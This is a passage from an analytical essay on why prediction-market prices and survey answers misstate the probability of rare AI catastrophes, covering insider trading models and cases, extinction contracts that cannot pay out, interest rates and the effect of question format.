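Surveys and tournaments don't have this problem, because nobody has to lock up money to answer a question. So long waits for payment are no reason to lower the XPT's medians or Metaculus's 1%. They might affect Manifold's 5% for mass deaths from AI before 2030, because traders can't use play money staked on that question for others until they sell or the market closes.

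## Traders who know more than the rest

Even a contract that settles tomorrow on an exchange with no fees can be overpriced if some traders know more than others. An *insider* is someone who knows something about the outcome that the price does not yet reflect. Insiders' trades move the price toward the truth, but people who suspect that insiders are present charge more to take the other side of a bet, and they may charge most on longshots.

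### A bookmaker who fears insiders

The economist Hyun Song Shin studied this problem in three papers on bookmakers between 1991 and 1993. Whelan (2024), in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, sets out the 1992 model. In this model, every bettor stakes one dollar, and a share *z* of them are insiders who know the winner. Each of the other bettors is certain, rightly or wrongly, that a particular outcome will win, and the share of them who back each outcome equals its true chance.

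Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.1%, and 2% of 100,000 bettors are insiders. Of the other 98,000, only 98 (0.1%) bet that the event will happen. If it does, the bookmaker has to pay those 98 people and all 2,000 insiders, so insiders hold 95% of the winning bets, compared with 2% if it doesn't happen. The bookmaker can't tell who is informed, so he protects himself by shortening the odds, especially on the longshot, where few uninformed bets help cover his losses to insiders.

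Shin also assumed that competition leaves the bookmaker with no profit on average. If *p* is an outcome's true chance, the price of a one-dollar claim on it is then

price = *S* × √(*z* × *p* + (1 − *z*) × *p*²)

where *S* is the sum of the square roots for all the outcomes. Without insiders, the price equals *p*. With 2% insiders and a 0.1% event, the two square roots are 0.00458 and 0.99901, *S* is 1.0036, and the event costs 0.46 cents. The table gives the probabilities that the odds imply for other events with two outcomes, after removing the bookmaker's margin.

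| True chance | Implied by the odds with 2% insiders | Ratio error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 10.8% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.46% | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.14% | 14 |

The formula isn't reliable for the last two rows. In the 0.1% case, it prices the near-certain outcome at 100.26 cents, which nobody would pay to win a dollar. If the bookmaker charged exactly a dollar for that outcome, then to break even he would need to charge about 1.06 cents for the longshot, more than twice the formula's price.

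### How many insiders there are

Shin (1993), in *Measuring the Incidence of Insider Trading in a Market for State-Contingent Claims*, argued that bookmakers' margins can be used to estimate how common insiders are, because bookmakers widen their margins to recover what they lose to insiders. Later researchers used the model to calculate *z*, the share of money bet by insiders, for single events. When Whelan applied the method to professional tennis and European soccer, the results implied that insiders placed between 3% and 6% of the money.

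He doesn't believe those figures. The method assumes that bookmakers make no profit on bets, but the company that owns Paddy Power reported margins of 10.7% in 2022 and 11.8% in 2023 on its British and Irish sports betting. Suppose two players are evenly matched, nobody has inside information, and the bookmaker charges 52.5 cents for a bet on either player that pays a dollar if it wins. The method would give an estimate of 5% insiders, though the 5% is just the bookmaker's margin.

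*How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?* (Whelan, 2023) also challenges the theory by revisiting Shin's 1991 model, in which bettors disagree about the chances and care about the odds. In that model, insiders worsen the odds on both teams by the same proportion, and the bias comes from disagreement. Suppose a favorite has a 70% chance, and bettors' estimates are spread evenly from 60% to 80%. At fair odds, half of them would back each team. If the bookmaker cuts both payouts by 10%, only 11% of bettors still want the favorite, but 33% still want the longshot. The bookmaker can therefore cut the payout on the longshot by more, even if nobody is better informed.

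When Whelan gave the bettors more realistic beliefs, insiders increased the bias only slightly. For a favorite with a 60% chance of winning, raising the insiders' share of the money from zero to 10% moved the ratio of the two teams' payouts from 0.682 to 0.685. The bookmaker would have gone out of business well before insiders reached that share, since with 5% insiders he could profit only from matches in which the favorite had more than an 85% chance.

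So the 1992 model's large effect depends on bettors who ignore the odds. Whelan found that even with such bettors, insiders would have to place at least 10% of the money to produce the losses seen on extreme longshots. Insiders are probably a minor cause of the bias at bookmakers.

### Private information in a betting pool

Private information can distort the odds even in a pari-mutuel pool, where no bookmaker is setting odds to protect himself. *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias in Parimutuel Predictions* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2010) traces the bias to people betting at the same time, each on private information, without knowing how the others are betting.

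For example, suppose two horses look equally good to the public. Each of 100 bettors gets a private tip that is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and bets a dollar on the horse it favors. If 55 back horse A and 45 back horse B, the odds imply that B has a 45% chance, ignoring the track's take. But ten more tips favor A than B, and each extra tip multiplies the odds on A by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Since 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58, B's true chance is only 1.7%. The final odds are much too close to even, so the longshot, B, is badly overpriced.

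Anyone who saw the final split could work this out and bet on A, but by then betting has closed. The explanation in *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2008) depends on bettors being unable to act on the surprise that the final odds reveal.

With fewer bettors, the bias can reverse. If four out of five bettors back A, the odds imply that B has a 20% chance. But A leads by just three tips, so B's true chance is 23%, which the odds slightly understate. If the tips were worthless, the split would be pure noise and B's chance would still be 50%. Noise makes the odds too extreme, while unused information makes them too moderate. The direction of the bias depends on which effect is stronger, which Ottaviani and Sørensen link to the number of bettors and outcomes, how much bettors know, and how many bet for fun.

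This might help explain why the bias differs between racetracks. We can learn little from it about how people judge rare events, because the same mechanism works on horses with even chances.

### Why an exchange is different

On an exchange such as Kalshi or Polymarket, traders see the current offers and know what they will pay. If an informed trader's purchase raises the price, everyone can trade again in response before the market closes. This removes most of Ottaviani and Sørensen's effect, except perhaps in the last few minutes.

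Shin's problem remains, because anyone who posts an offer may end up trading with an insider. Imagine a million contracts, each with a 0.1% chance of paying out and each attracting one trader. As before, 2% of the traders are insiders, and 0.1% of the others buy Yes. About 1,000 of the events happen, and in 20 of those cases the trader is an insider who buys Yes. Outsiders buy another 980 Yes contracts, and one of those wins by luck. Sellers therefore pay out on 21 of every 1,000 Yes contracts they sell and must charge 2.1 cents per contract to break even, although the true chance is 0.1%.

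Almost everyone else buys No, so people who offer to buy Yes can't safely pay more than about 0.1 cents. A site that displays the midpoint between the bid and ask prices would show 1.1%, 11 times too high. But if half the outsiders bought Yes, insiders would be a small share of Yes buyers, and sellers would need to charge only 0.104 cents. Fear of insiders therefore raises prices most in contracts that few other people want to buy.

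Spreads of this kind exist in AI markets. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* included a contract on a valuation below $1.25 trillion. Yes cost 2.4 cents and No cost 99.4 cents, so the highest bid for Yes was 0.6 cents. The site showed the midpoint, 1.5%. Only about $12,000 had gone into that contract, so the wide spread may reflect a lack of interest more than a fear of insiders.

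Sellers' fear of insiders also can't easily explain the losses on Kalshi. If sellers raised prices only enough to recover what they lost to insiders, buyers as a group would break even, because the insiders' gains would offset the other buyers' losses. But buyers of cheap contracts lost most of their money on average. That average gave large trades no extra weight, so it could understate the gains from a few large informed purchases, but those purchases would have to be very large to offset the other buyers' losses.

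### What AI company staff know and may trade on

Staff at AI companies often know when a model will launch, how well it performs in tests and whether something has gone wrong. At least one has traded on such knowledge, according to OpenAI. In February 2026, Gizmodo, citing Wired, reported that the company had fired an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". According to the Wired report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, this was the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone over such trades.

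The data firm Unusual Whales has flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Thirteen new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its browser, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). Another new account made over $16,000 by betting on Sam Altman's return after OpenAI's board removed him in November 2023. None of this proves the traders were insiders. Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand, so some lucky bets are bound to look suspicious.

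The best-documented case at a company that develops AI concerned search rankings. In May 2026, federal prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that he used confidential company information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission filed a civil complaint the same day, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that the engineer asked the court in September to dismiss the charges.

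Companies and exchanges have their own rules. OpenAI forbids staff to use its confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. Kalshi now asks traders in some sensitive markets about their jobs and has set up a channel for whistleblowers, according to 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi fined a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 and suspended him for two years over about $4,000 in trades.

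In October 2026, Kalshi was examining a handful of small longshot bets that had correctly picked the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026).

### Whether insiders make prices more accurate

Some people who use prediction markets for information welcome insiders. *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on forecasting, argues that insider trading "should only increase accuracy", since it harms other traders but helps anyone who wants to know what will happen. Twelve hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize was announced, a large bet raised María Corina Machado's price on Polymarket from 4% to 73%, and she won. The trader may have found a draft of the announcement on the Nobel website. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes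 a drawback of such trading.

These examples concern prices after an informed trade. Machado's price was 4% until half a day before the announcement, and the suspicious bets on OpenAI's browser came hours before the launch. Both came too late to help someone who wanted a forecast a month ahead. In the meantime, the risk of trading against an insider keeps spreads wide and may drive away other traders.

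Insiders also have much more reason to correct a longshot's price upward than downward. Suppose a contract on an AI model's release this month costs 2 cents. An employee who knows the release will happen can turn $1,000 into $50,000, if her buying doesn't move the price. One who knows it won't happen can spend $1,000 on No contracts and gain about $20. Few people would risk their job for that, so a longshot may stay overpriced even if hundreds of employees know the release won't happen.

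Some insiders can change the outcome, or at least the evidence that settles the bet. Polymarket traders once bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, and maps from the Institute for the Study of War decided the result. According to Astral Codex Ten, the maps wrongly showed the town as captured a few hours before the deadline, and Yes won. The institute called the edit unapproved and fired a staff member. A price that rose before such an edit would have correctly predicted the payout but not what happened in the war. An AI company's staff could similarly rush a release to meet a contract's deadline or delay an incident report until after it.

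On balance, insiders probably improve prices shortly before an event, at some cost to the accuracy of earlier prices.

### The direction for precursor events

Many precursor events have insiders. Company staff may know of a security breach weeks before the public does, and officials know which restrictions they are drafting. If a contract on such an event is cheap and no insider has bought it, the market probability is likely too high, because sellers charge extra in case the buyer is an insider and because insiders who know the event won't happen gain little by betting against it. Once an insider buys, the price rises toward the correct value, but it may stay too low if she trades in small amounts to avoid notice.

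This matters little for events with roughly even chances. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050. If that were the true chance, Shin's formula would turn it into 61.8%, even if 2% of a bookmaker's bettors were insiders.

### A catastrophe that nobody intends

Shin's insiders can exist only when someone can know the result in advance. A horse's trainer may have been told to lose, and someone knows the planned date of a launch. Some people also knew beforehand about the raid that captured Venezuela's president, and ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026) reports that a soldier who took part faces charges for betting on it. People planning a mass killing with AI would be insiders too, but nobody can know about an accident in advance in the same way.

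A laboratory's staff could know only that the danger is greater or smaller than the public thinks. Whelan shows that partly informed bettors affect the odds in proportion to how often their information reveals the outcome. If 2% of bettors have information that reveals it one time in fifty, and otherwise know no more than anyone else, they affect the odds as much as if 0.04% of bettors were perfect insiders. Shin's formula would then price a 0.1% event at 0.12%, instead of the 0.46% it would give if the full 2% were perfect insiders.

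Such knowledge is also hard to profit from. Suppose an employee learns that the chance of a catastrophe next year is 0.5%, when everyone else thinks it is 0.1%. If a $1 Yes share cost 0.2 cents, a $1,000 bet would return $2,500 on average, but she would lose everything 99.5% of the time. On an exchange with a minimum price of 1 cent, she would have no reason to buy. Her employer may forbid the trade, prosecutors might treat it as fraud, and if she won, her account would show that she had known of the danger and bet on it. If she were that worried, she would more likely warn her colleagues or a regulator.

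Fear of trading against insiders should therefore raise the price of a catastrophe contract only slightly. The larger problem is that what laboratory staff know may never reach the price, which could then be too high if their private evidence is reassuring or too low if it is alarming. Surveys can include these staff without asking them to trade, but a few well-informed answers will barely move a median. If a contract on next week's model release is cheap and there is no sudden buying, that is some evidence that the release isn't coming, but a quiet market in AI catastrophe wouldn't be comparable evidence that catastrophe is unlikely.

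## Bets on disasters that change what money is worth

Even an employee who could bet on a catastrophe without risking her job would have to consider what the winnings would be worth afterward. If everyone is dead, a winning contract is worth nothing, which pulls its price below the true probability. If most people survive but have lost much of what they owned, a dollar may matter more to them than it did before, which pushes the price above the true probability.

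### A contract that nobody can collect

Consider a contract that pays one dollar if humanity goes extinct by 2100. The usual case against taking its price seriously has two premises:

1. If humanity goes extinct, nobody can collect the dollar.
2. Traders value a contract only for the money they expect to collect and spend.

If both are true, Yes is worth nothing to anyone. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that traders therefore have an incentive to bet on No, since a bet on Yes can never win. Suppose every trader puts the chance of extinction at 30%. Someone who sells Yes at 5 cents keeps the 5 cents if humanity survives, and if it doesn't, nobody is left to collect the dollar. Competition among such sellers would push the price toward zero, just as it would if the risk were one in a million.

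The same reasoning distorts contracts that cover extinction along with lesser disasters, as the XPT's definition of an AI catastrophe does. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a survivable disaster and a 3% chance of extinction. A buyer who pays *p* dollars gains 1 − *p* in the first case and loses *p* in the 95% of cases with no catastrophe. In the remaining 3%, money is of no use to her. She breaks even when

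0.02 × (1 − *p*) = 0.95 × *p*

which gives *p* = 2/97, or about 2.06 cents. The true chance of a catastrophe is 5%, but the price leaves out the 3%. A much larger risk of extinction would hardly show up either:

| Survivable disaster | Extinction | True chance of a catastrophe | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 2% | 2.0 cents |
| 2% | 3% | 5% | 2.1 cents |
| 2% | 30% | 32% | 2.9 cents |

The price tends toward the chance of the event *given that* people survive until the contract settles. This can make the price too low for events that could lead to extinction. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI system escapes its developer's control by 2035, and that in 30% of those cases everyone dies before the contract settles. Out of 100 cases, people survive in 94, and the escape happens in 14 of those, so the price tends toward 14.9 cents instead of 20. For events that make extinction less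 likely, the price tends to be too high. If there is a 50% chance of a treaty, and the risk of extinction is zero with it and 6% without it, the price tends toward 50/97, or 51.5 cents.

These errors depend on extinction coming before the contract settles. A contract that pays the day after an AI escapes leaves the winner time to spend the money. Most contracts on today's exchanges settle within weeks, so the risk of extinction before they settle is tiny and the distortion is usually negligible, but it matters for contracts that run for decades.

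### Why extinction markets don't trade at zero

Manifold's users bet a play currency called mana. James Dillard's market there, *Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100*, had 814 traders and stood at 14% in June 2026, according to *Manifold Creator*, a listing of his markets. That is seven times the 2% on lbiii's similar Metaculus question in October 2025.

The second premise is the weak one, because people trade to express an opinion, to influence what others think, or to impress other users. Mana is worth little except as a sign of skill. Nine people have traded in a Manifold market on which organization will have built the AI if an AI wipes out humanity, although no trader could live to see that question answered. Anthropic led with 55% in May 2026. A commenter on Kendiukhov's LessWrong post *AI doom markets* calls such markets "mana-weighted polls".

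Traders seem to argue about these markets as they would about a poll. In a Manifold market on human extinction before 2030, one commenter tried to show that a 14% probability wasn't absurd by multiplying five Metaculus forecasts, starting with a 50% chance of weak general AI by 2027 and ending with a 40% chance of extinction once 95% of people have died. The product was 3.6%, but the commenter argued that the real figure was much higher because the forecasts were correlated.

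Traders can also profit from Yes shares without an extinction, by buying at 10 cents and selling at 20 when others become more worried. Skeptics have little reason to bet a high price down, because they must wait decades to be paid. At 14%, someone certain that humanity will survive can pay 86 mana for a No share that returns 100 in 2100, a gain of about 0.2% a year.

The first premise also has an exception. The rules of the 2030 market count only biological humans, so if everyone had become a computer upload, the market would resolve Yes and the uploads could collect their winnings.

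None of this makes the prices accurate. The commenter who did the multiplication also noticed that the 2030 market, which covers extinction from any cause, had a lower price than a market limited to extinction by AI, so at least one price had to be wrong. In an election market, traders would soon profit from closing such a gap. An extinction price, whether 1% or 14%, is therefore poor evidence of how likely extinction is.

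Surveys mostly avoid this problem because respondents don't have to pay for Yes. A forecaster who cares about her record does have a reason to answer 0%, since no one would be left to mark it wrong if humanity died out. But she gains little by lying, because an answer of 2% adds only 0.0004 to her Brier score on the question if humanity survives.

### When money is scarcer afterward

Homeowners knowingly pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss from fire, because a dollar is worth more to them after a fire than before it. For the same reason, traders can pay more than the expected payout for a contract that pays after a disaster, even if they all agree on the odds.

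The premium depends on the event being linked to people's wealth. *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets* (2024) gives the example of a bet on whether the number of sunspots will be odd or even. Neither result makes anyone richer or poorer, so a dollar won on "odd" is worth the same as one won on "even". A catastrophe is different. Let *k* be the value of a dollar after the disaster divided by its value if the disaster doesn't happen, and let *q* be the true probability. Then

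price = *kq* / (*kq* + 1 − *q*)

An extinction contract is the case where *k* is zero. For a true chance of 2%, the formula gives these prices:

| Situation after the disaster | *k* | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is alive | 0 | 0 |
| The exchange honors only half of winning contracts | 0.5 | 1.0 cents |
| Money is worth the same as before | 1 | 2.0 cents |
| Survivors have half their former wealth, log utility | 2 | 3.9 cents |
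| The same loss, with risk aversion of 1.5 | 2.8 | 5.5 cents |

If *k* is 2, a price of 2 cents reflects a true chance of about 1%. The ratio of price to true chance is smaller for likelier events. It is 1.33 when the true chance is 50% and 1.82 when it is 10%, and it approaches 2 as the chance shrinks further.

Insurers' multiples of the expected loss generally keep rising as disasters become less likely, because someone has to set aside money for the full loss however unlikely it is. Investors in a *catastrophe bond*, for example, hand over cash, earn extra interest each year, and lose the cash if a specified disaster happens. Suppose they want 2 percentage points a year on top of the expected loss. For a disaster with a 5% annual chance, they charge 7%, or 1.4 times the expected loss. At a 1% chance they charge 3%, or three times the expected loss, and at 0.1% they charge 2.1%, or 21 times.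 Reading those rates as probabilities would suggest a steep longshot bias, even though the investors had made no mistake about the odds. The seller of a cheap Yes contract is in a similar position, since she puts up nearly a dollar to earn a few cents.

*k* might not be above 1 after an AI catastrophe. If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity but left buildings and machines standing, the average survivor could own more than before. The currency might also collapse, or the exchange might fail. The insurance premium is most plausible for disasters that destroy wealth but leave banks and courts working. In the earlier example, with a 2% chance of a survivable disaster and a 3% chance of extinction, a *k* of 2 in the survivable case raises the price from 2.1 to 4.0 cents, which is still below the true combined probability of 5%.

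Traders can already use prediction markets as insurance. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) describes how a Bitcoin owner could buy a contract that pays if Bitcoin's price falls below a threshold. An AI version would suit investors worried about an accident or a crash in AI stocks. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, says he fears operational and security failures far more than the end of humanity. He had in mind the faulty software update that wiped out a good part of CrowdStrike's market value. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) describes market concerns as mainly about overvaluation and too much investment in one industry.

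It is unclear whether anyone buys AI contracts for protection. A market as small as the one on Anthropic's valuation, where one contract had attracted about $12,000, could not protect even a small fund. If many people did buy for protection, they would raise the prices of contracts on the accidents that would hurt them, and those prices would overstate the risk.

### Loans repaid only if the world survives

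Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect winnings afterward, but can ask to be paid in advance. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030.

This removes the payout problem, because Yudkowsky could spend the $100 before any catastrophe. But the terms are hard to turn into a probability. They amount to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and an ordinary bank loan would also go unpaid after an extinction. So someone who could borrow from a bank at 3% above inflation would do better there, even if she were certain of extinction. Someone who needed cash might accept Caplan's terms without fearing AI, and a lender might offer them simply because 5.5%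 is a good return.

Commenters on Econlib (2017), where Caplan wrote about the bet, raised other difficulties. One thought the main uncertainty was whether both men or their estates would remember to settle in 2030. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky clearly hopes to lose, which makes his beliefs even harder to infer.

Small probabilities would be hard to detect in the interest rates on such loans. A 1% chance of extinction over five years justifies about 0.2 percentage points of extra interest a year, and a lender's doubts about being repaid could easily add more than that. Collateral would ease those doubts, but a borrower can't spend money she has locked away as a guarantee.

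Fear of extinction does not necessarily lead people to borrow, either. Someone who puts the chance at 50% will still owe her debts if it does not happen. *Bets on an Extreme Future* considers low saving as an indirect sign of such beliefs, but notes that saving little would also make sense for people who expected a utopia or dystopia in which savings did not matter. People may also save little because they expect to die soon themselves.

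### Reading beliefs from interest rates

If every ordinary loan already lapses at the end of the world, widespread fear of extinction might raise interest rates in general. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that it would. People who expect everyone to die have little reason to save. People who expect AI to make them far richer also save less, because they will need the money less later. In both cases lenders become scarcer, and real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, go up. In the simplest textbook model,

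real rate = impatience + annual chance of extinction + γ × growth in consumption

where γ is the measure of risk aversion that equals 1 under log utility.

A bet on rising interest rates has two advantages over an extinction contract. The trader can profit as soon as other investors become more worried, while money can still buy things, and the market for government bonds is very large.

Chow and colleagues argued in an earlier forum post that low real rates over 30 to 50 years meant either that transformative AI was a long way off or that markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. In the later paper, they use inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts for 89, and find that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates. That supports the growth part of the theory. For extinction, they rely on the models and on research into how mortality affects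 saving.

At the probabilities that matter here, extinction risk affects real interest rates too little to measure. The XPT's AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, or about 0.04% a year if spread evenly. The superforecasters gave 0.38%, or about 0.005% a year. Under log utility, expecting one extra percentage point of annual growth would raise the real rate by one point, about 25 times the effect of the experts' annual extinction risk. Investors' expectations of imminent doom might be detectable in rates, but the difference between a 0.4% and a 3% risk this century can't be.

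A high interest rate also doesn't show whether investors expect a beneficial or a disastrous AI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) predicts high rates before either one, and suggests looking at other prices as well. For example, enjoyable goods might rise in price before a disaster as people rushed to spend their wealth. Stock prices are less helpful. Chow and colleagues note that growth and extinction could push them in opposite directions, and that even the effect of growth is uncertain.

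Other economists dispute the link between AI and rates, or offer different reasons for it. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that AI could make future goods so much better that a dollar would buy more enjoyment later than now. People would then save more, and rates would fall. Maresca (2025) finds that rates could rise well before any breakthrough because households want wealth for the strategic advantage it would bring once transformative AI arrives. The Clark Center Forum puts the largest cloud companies' investment at around $800 billion in 2026, and borrowing on that scale to pay for construction can also raise rates, even if no lender has thought about extinction.

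Many investors apparently haven't considered the risk. An S&P analyst told Peck "No" when asked whether he cared about an AI apocalypse. Some saw the warnings as good for AI companies, since businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves. Low rates would then be weak evidence about the risk, because the people setting them weren't considering it.

### Shelters, survivors and public statements

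The economist Robin Hanson has suggested trading tickets to refuges. The tickets would become more valuable as people grew more afraid of a disaster. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* mentions the idea and notes that some markets might outlast a disaster, but expresses doubt that markets can do much to curb people's irrationality about such risks. A ticket's price would also depend on how well buyers expected the refuge to work. If they thought no refuge could keep out a hostile AI, tickets would be cheap even when the danger was high.

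Another approach is to let survivors judge the risk. On Manifold, people trade on what experts in 2100 will say was the right probability, in 2023, of AI causing extinction or something worse before 2075. By September 2025, 17 traders had put the answer at 38%. The market's creator promises to poll the experts, though one trader asked what would happen if the creator was dead by then. Yes holders can be alive to collect, but the experts will all come from a world that survived, so they may underestimate the danger.

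Kendiukhov proposed a market that could settle much sooner, on whether Yudkowsky will say he is more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. A winner might have months to spend the money. But the price would mostly measure the traders' opinion of Yudkowsky, who might say it when the risk was low or never say it when the risk was high.

### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Markets on smaller disasters avoid most of these problems, because the winners would usually be alive and the exchange would probably still work. In wars and epidemics, the chance of exceeding a death toll often falls by roughly the same factor each time the toll grows tenfold, a pattern called a *power law*. If AI disasters followed a power law, forecasters could estimate the probability of the largest ones from the prices of bets on small ones.

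Suppose the price of one contract implies a 10% chance of at least a million deaths, and the price of another implies a 5% chance of at least ten million. If the chance kept halving with each tenfold increase in deaths, it would be 1.25% for a billion deaths and about 0.7% for the deaths of all eight billion people. Lowering the second contract's price from 5 cents to 4 would more than halve that last estimate, to less than 0.3%. A one-cent error is well within the range of the biases on real exchanges.

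Existing markets of this sort are tiny. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* had eight traders in February 2026. Its prices implied a 3% chance before 2030, 15% before 2040 and 78% before 2100. The rules exclude incidents in which the AI's operators knew of the risk and ignored it, which could rule out many plausible disasters.

Attribution is a problem for larger disasters too. The creator of Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* had not decided how to treat disasters that AI only partly caused. He was less inclined to count a disaster if a human blunder was easy to identify, and more inclined if the AI's contribution explained why a pathogen was so deadly. Traders have to guess how he would rule as well as what will happen.

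Deaths from AI may not follow the power law. Yudkowsky objected on Manifold that an AI able to kill 5% of humans would usually kill everyone. If he is right, deaths could jump from thousands to eight billion with little in between, and the prices of contracts on medium-sized disasters would be no guide to the probability of extinction. Another user asked him what would produce such a jump. That can't be learned from contracts on smaller disasters, because a Yes holder collects nothing if the disaster kills everyone. The extrapolation therefore starts from prices that already leave out extinction, the outcome it is meant to estimate.

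Betting directly on the last step brings back the original payout problem. In a Manifold market on whether AI will reduce humanity below 5,000 people by 2100, traders put the chance at 66% if an AI catastrophe before 2050 meets an insufficient response, and at 4% if the response is adequate. Only two people had traded in it by May 2026, and neither could expect to collect on Yes. Metaculus avoids the payout problem by asking for a probability instead of a bet. In November 2025, a few dozen forecasters there gave a 22% chance that humanity would go extinct within 20 years if its population fell below 400 million this century, but they had no past case to base that estimate on.

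## How people and AI models put numbers on very unlikely events

Forecasters who only state a probability don't have to worry about collecting a payout, but their answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, asking in a new way lowered the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

### Percentages and odds

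The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, according to Williams. When it first asked them for percentages, their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the survey in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, and says his first thought was that the institute could have skipped the tournament and asked random people on the internet.

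The institute then surveyed the same people again, using a different form that listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming U.S. president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

| Group and format | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
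|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, percentages | 6% | 3% |
| Public, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. That lowers the expected death toll from 160 million people to about 270.

The second form both changed the format and added examples, so the result doesn't show which change lowered the answers. People also answered it second, and some may have taken the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high.

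Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results disagreed about why the answers were lower. One expected odds to lower the answers even without examples, because people see percentages in election forecasts and odds in lotteries. Another thought the examples mattered more and suggested testing this with two groups. One group would see the examples of rare events as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%. The other would answer in odds after seeing only everyday examples, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die.

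A different follow-up by the institute suggests that the examples do matter. When the institute removed the rarest ones, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger thinks these people may be badly calibrated, or may just mean that the risk is very low. In the second case, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million measures what they believe. He also mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI causing human extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

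Other surveys of Americans show that percentage estimates can look stable without being very informative. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, the median estimates from 395 people were a 1% chance of extinction within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. The 5% matches the XPT's public survey, but the first two figures are consistent only if the risk is about four times as high in the second half-century as in the first. A survey by the research group Rethink Priorities found a median estimate of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, over seven times the 2% in the XPT's survey, although the most common answer was about 1%.

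### Would experts change their answers too?

As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

Another commenter replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. Suppose the odds format lowered the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold. The median for AI extinction by 2100 would become about 1 in 263,000 among superforecasters and 1 in 333,000 among experts. The experts would then be slightly less worried than the superforecasters, and most of the disagreement that the tournament failed to resolve would disappear.

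The tournament's results make such a large drop hard to believe, at least for superforecasters. Their median for human extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so they were able to give tiny answers in percentages. Their figure for 2100 was 3,800 times as high. They may have thought that AI would become far more dangerous after 2030, or they may have thought less carefully about small numbers when the date was distant.

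### How a scale shapes the answer

A percentage scale leaves little room for rare events. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), researchers asked experts on esophageal cancer to mark their estimates on a line labeled 0, 0.5 and 1. The experts had to put several estimates on the same line, and they seemed to space the marks to look good. On a 10-centimeter line, a 1% chance is one millimeter from the zero end, and a 0.1% chance is a tenth of a millimeter from it, about the thickness of a sheet of paper.

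The researchers also asked the experts to imagine a hundred patients with certain characteristics. This was difficult because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. It would also have been a poor way to express very small chances, since the smallest answer above zero is one patient, or 1%.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests using frequencies for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals. But it warns against comparing frequencies with different denominators, because readers may think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. If some of the XPT's survey respondents made that mistake, they would have entered a larger X in "1 in X" to express more worry, and the median would understate the public's worry. Showing respondents each answer as both a percentage and a frequency would catch some of these errors.

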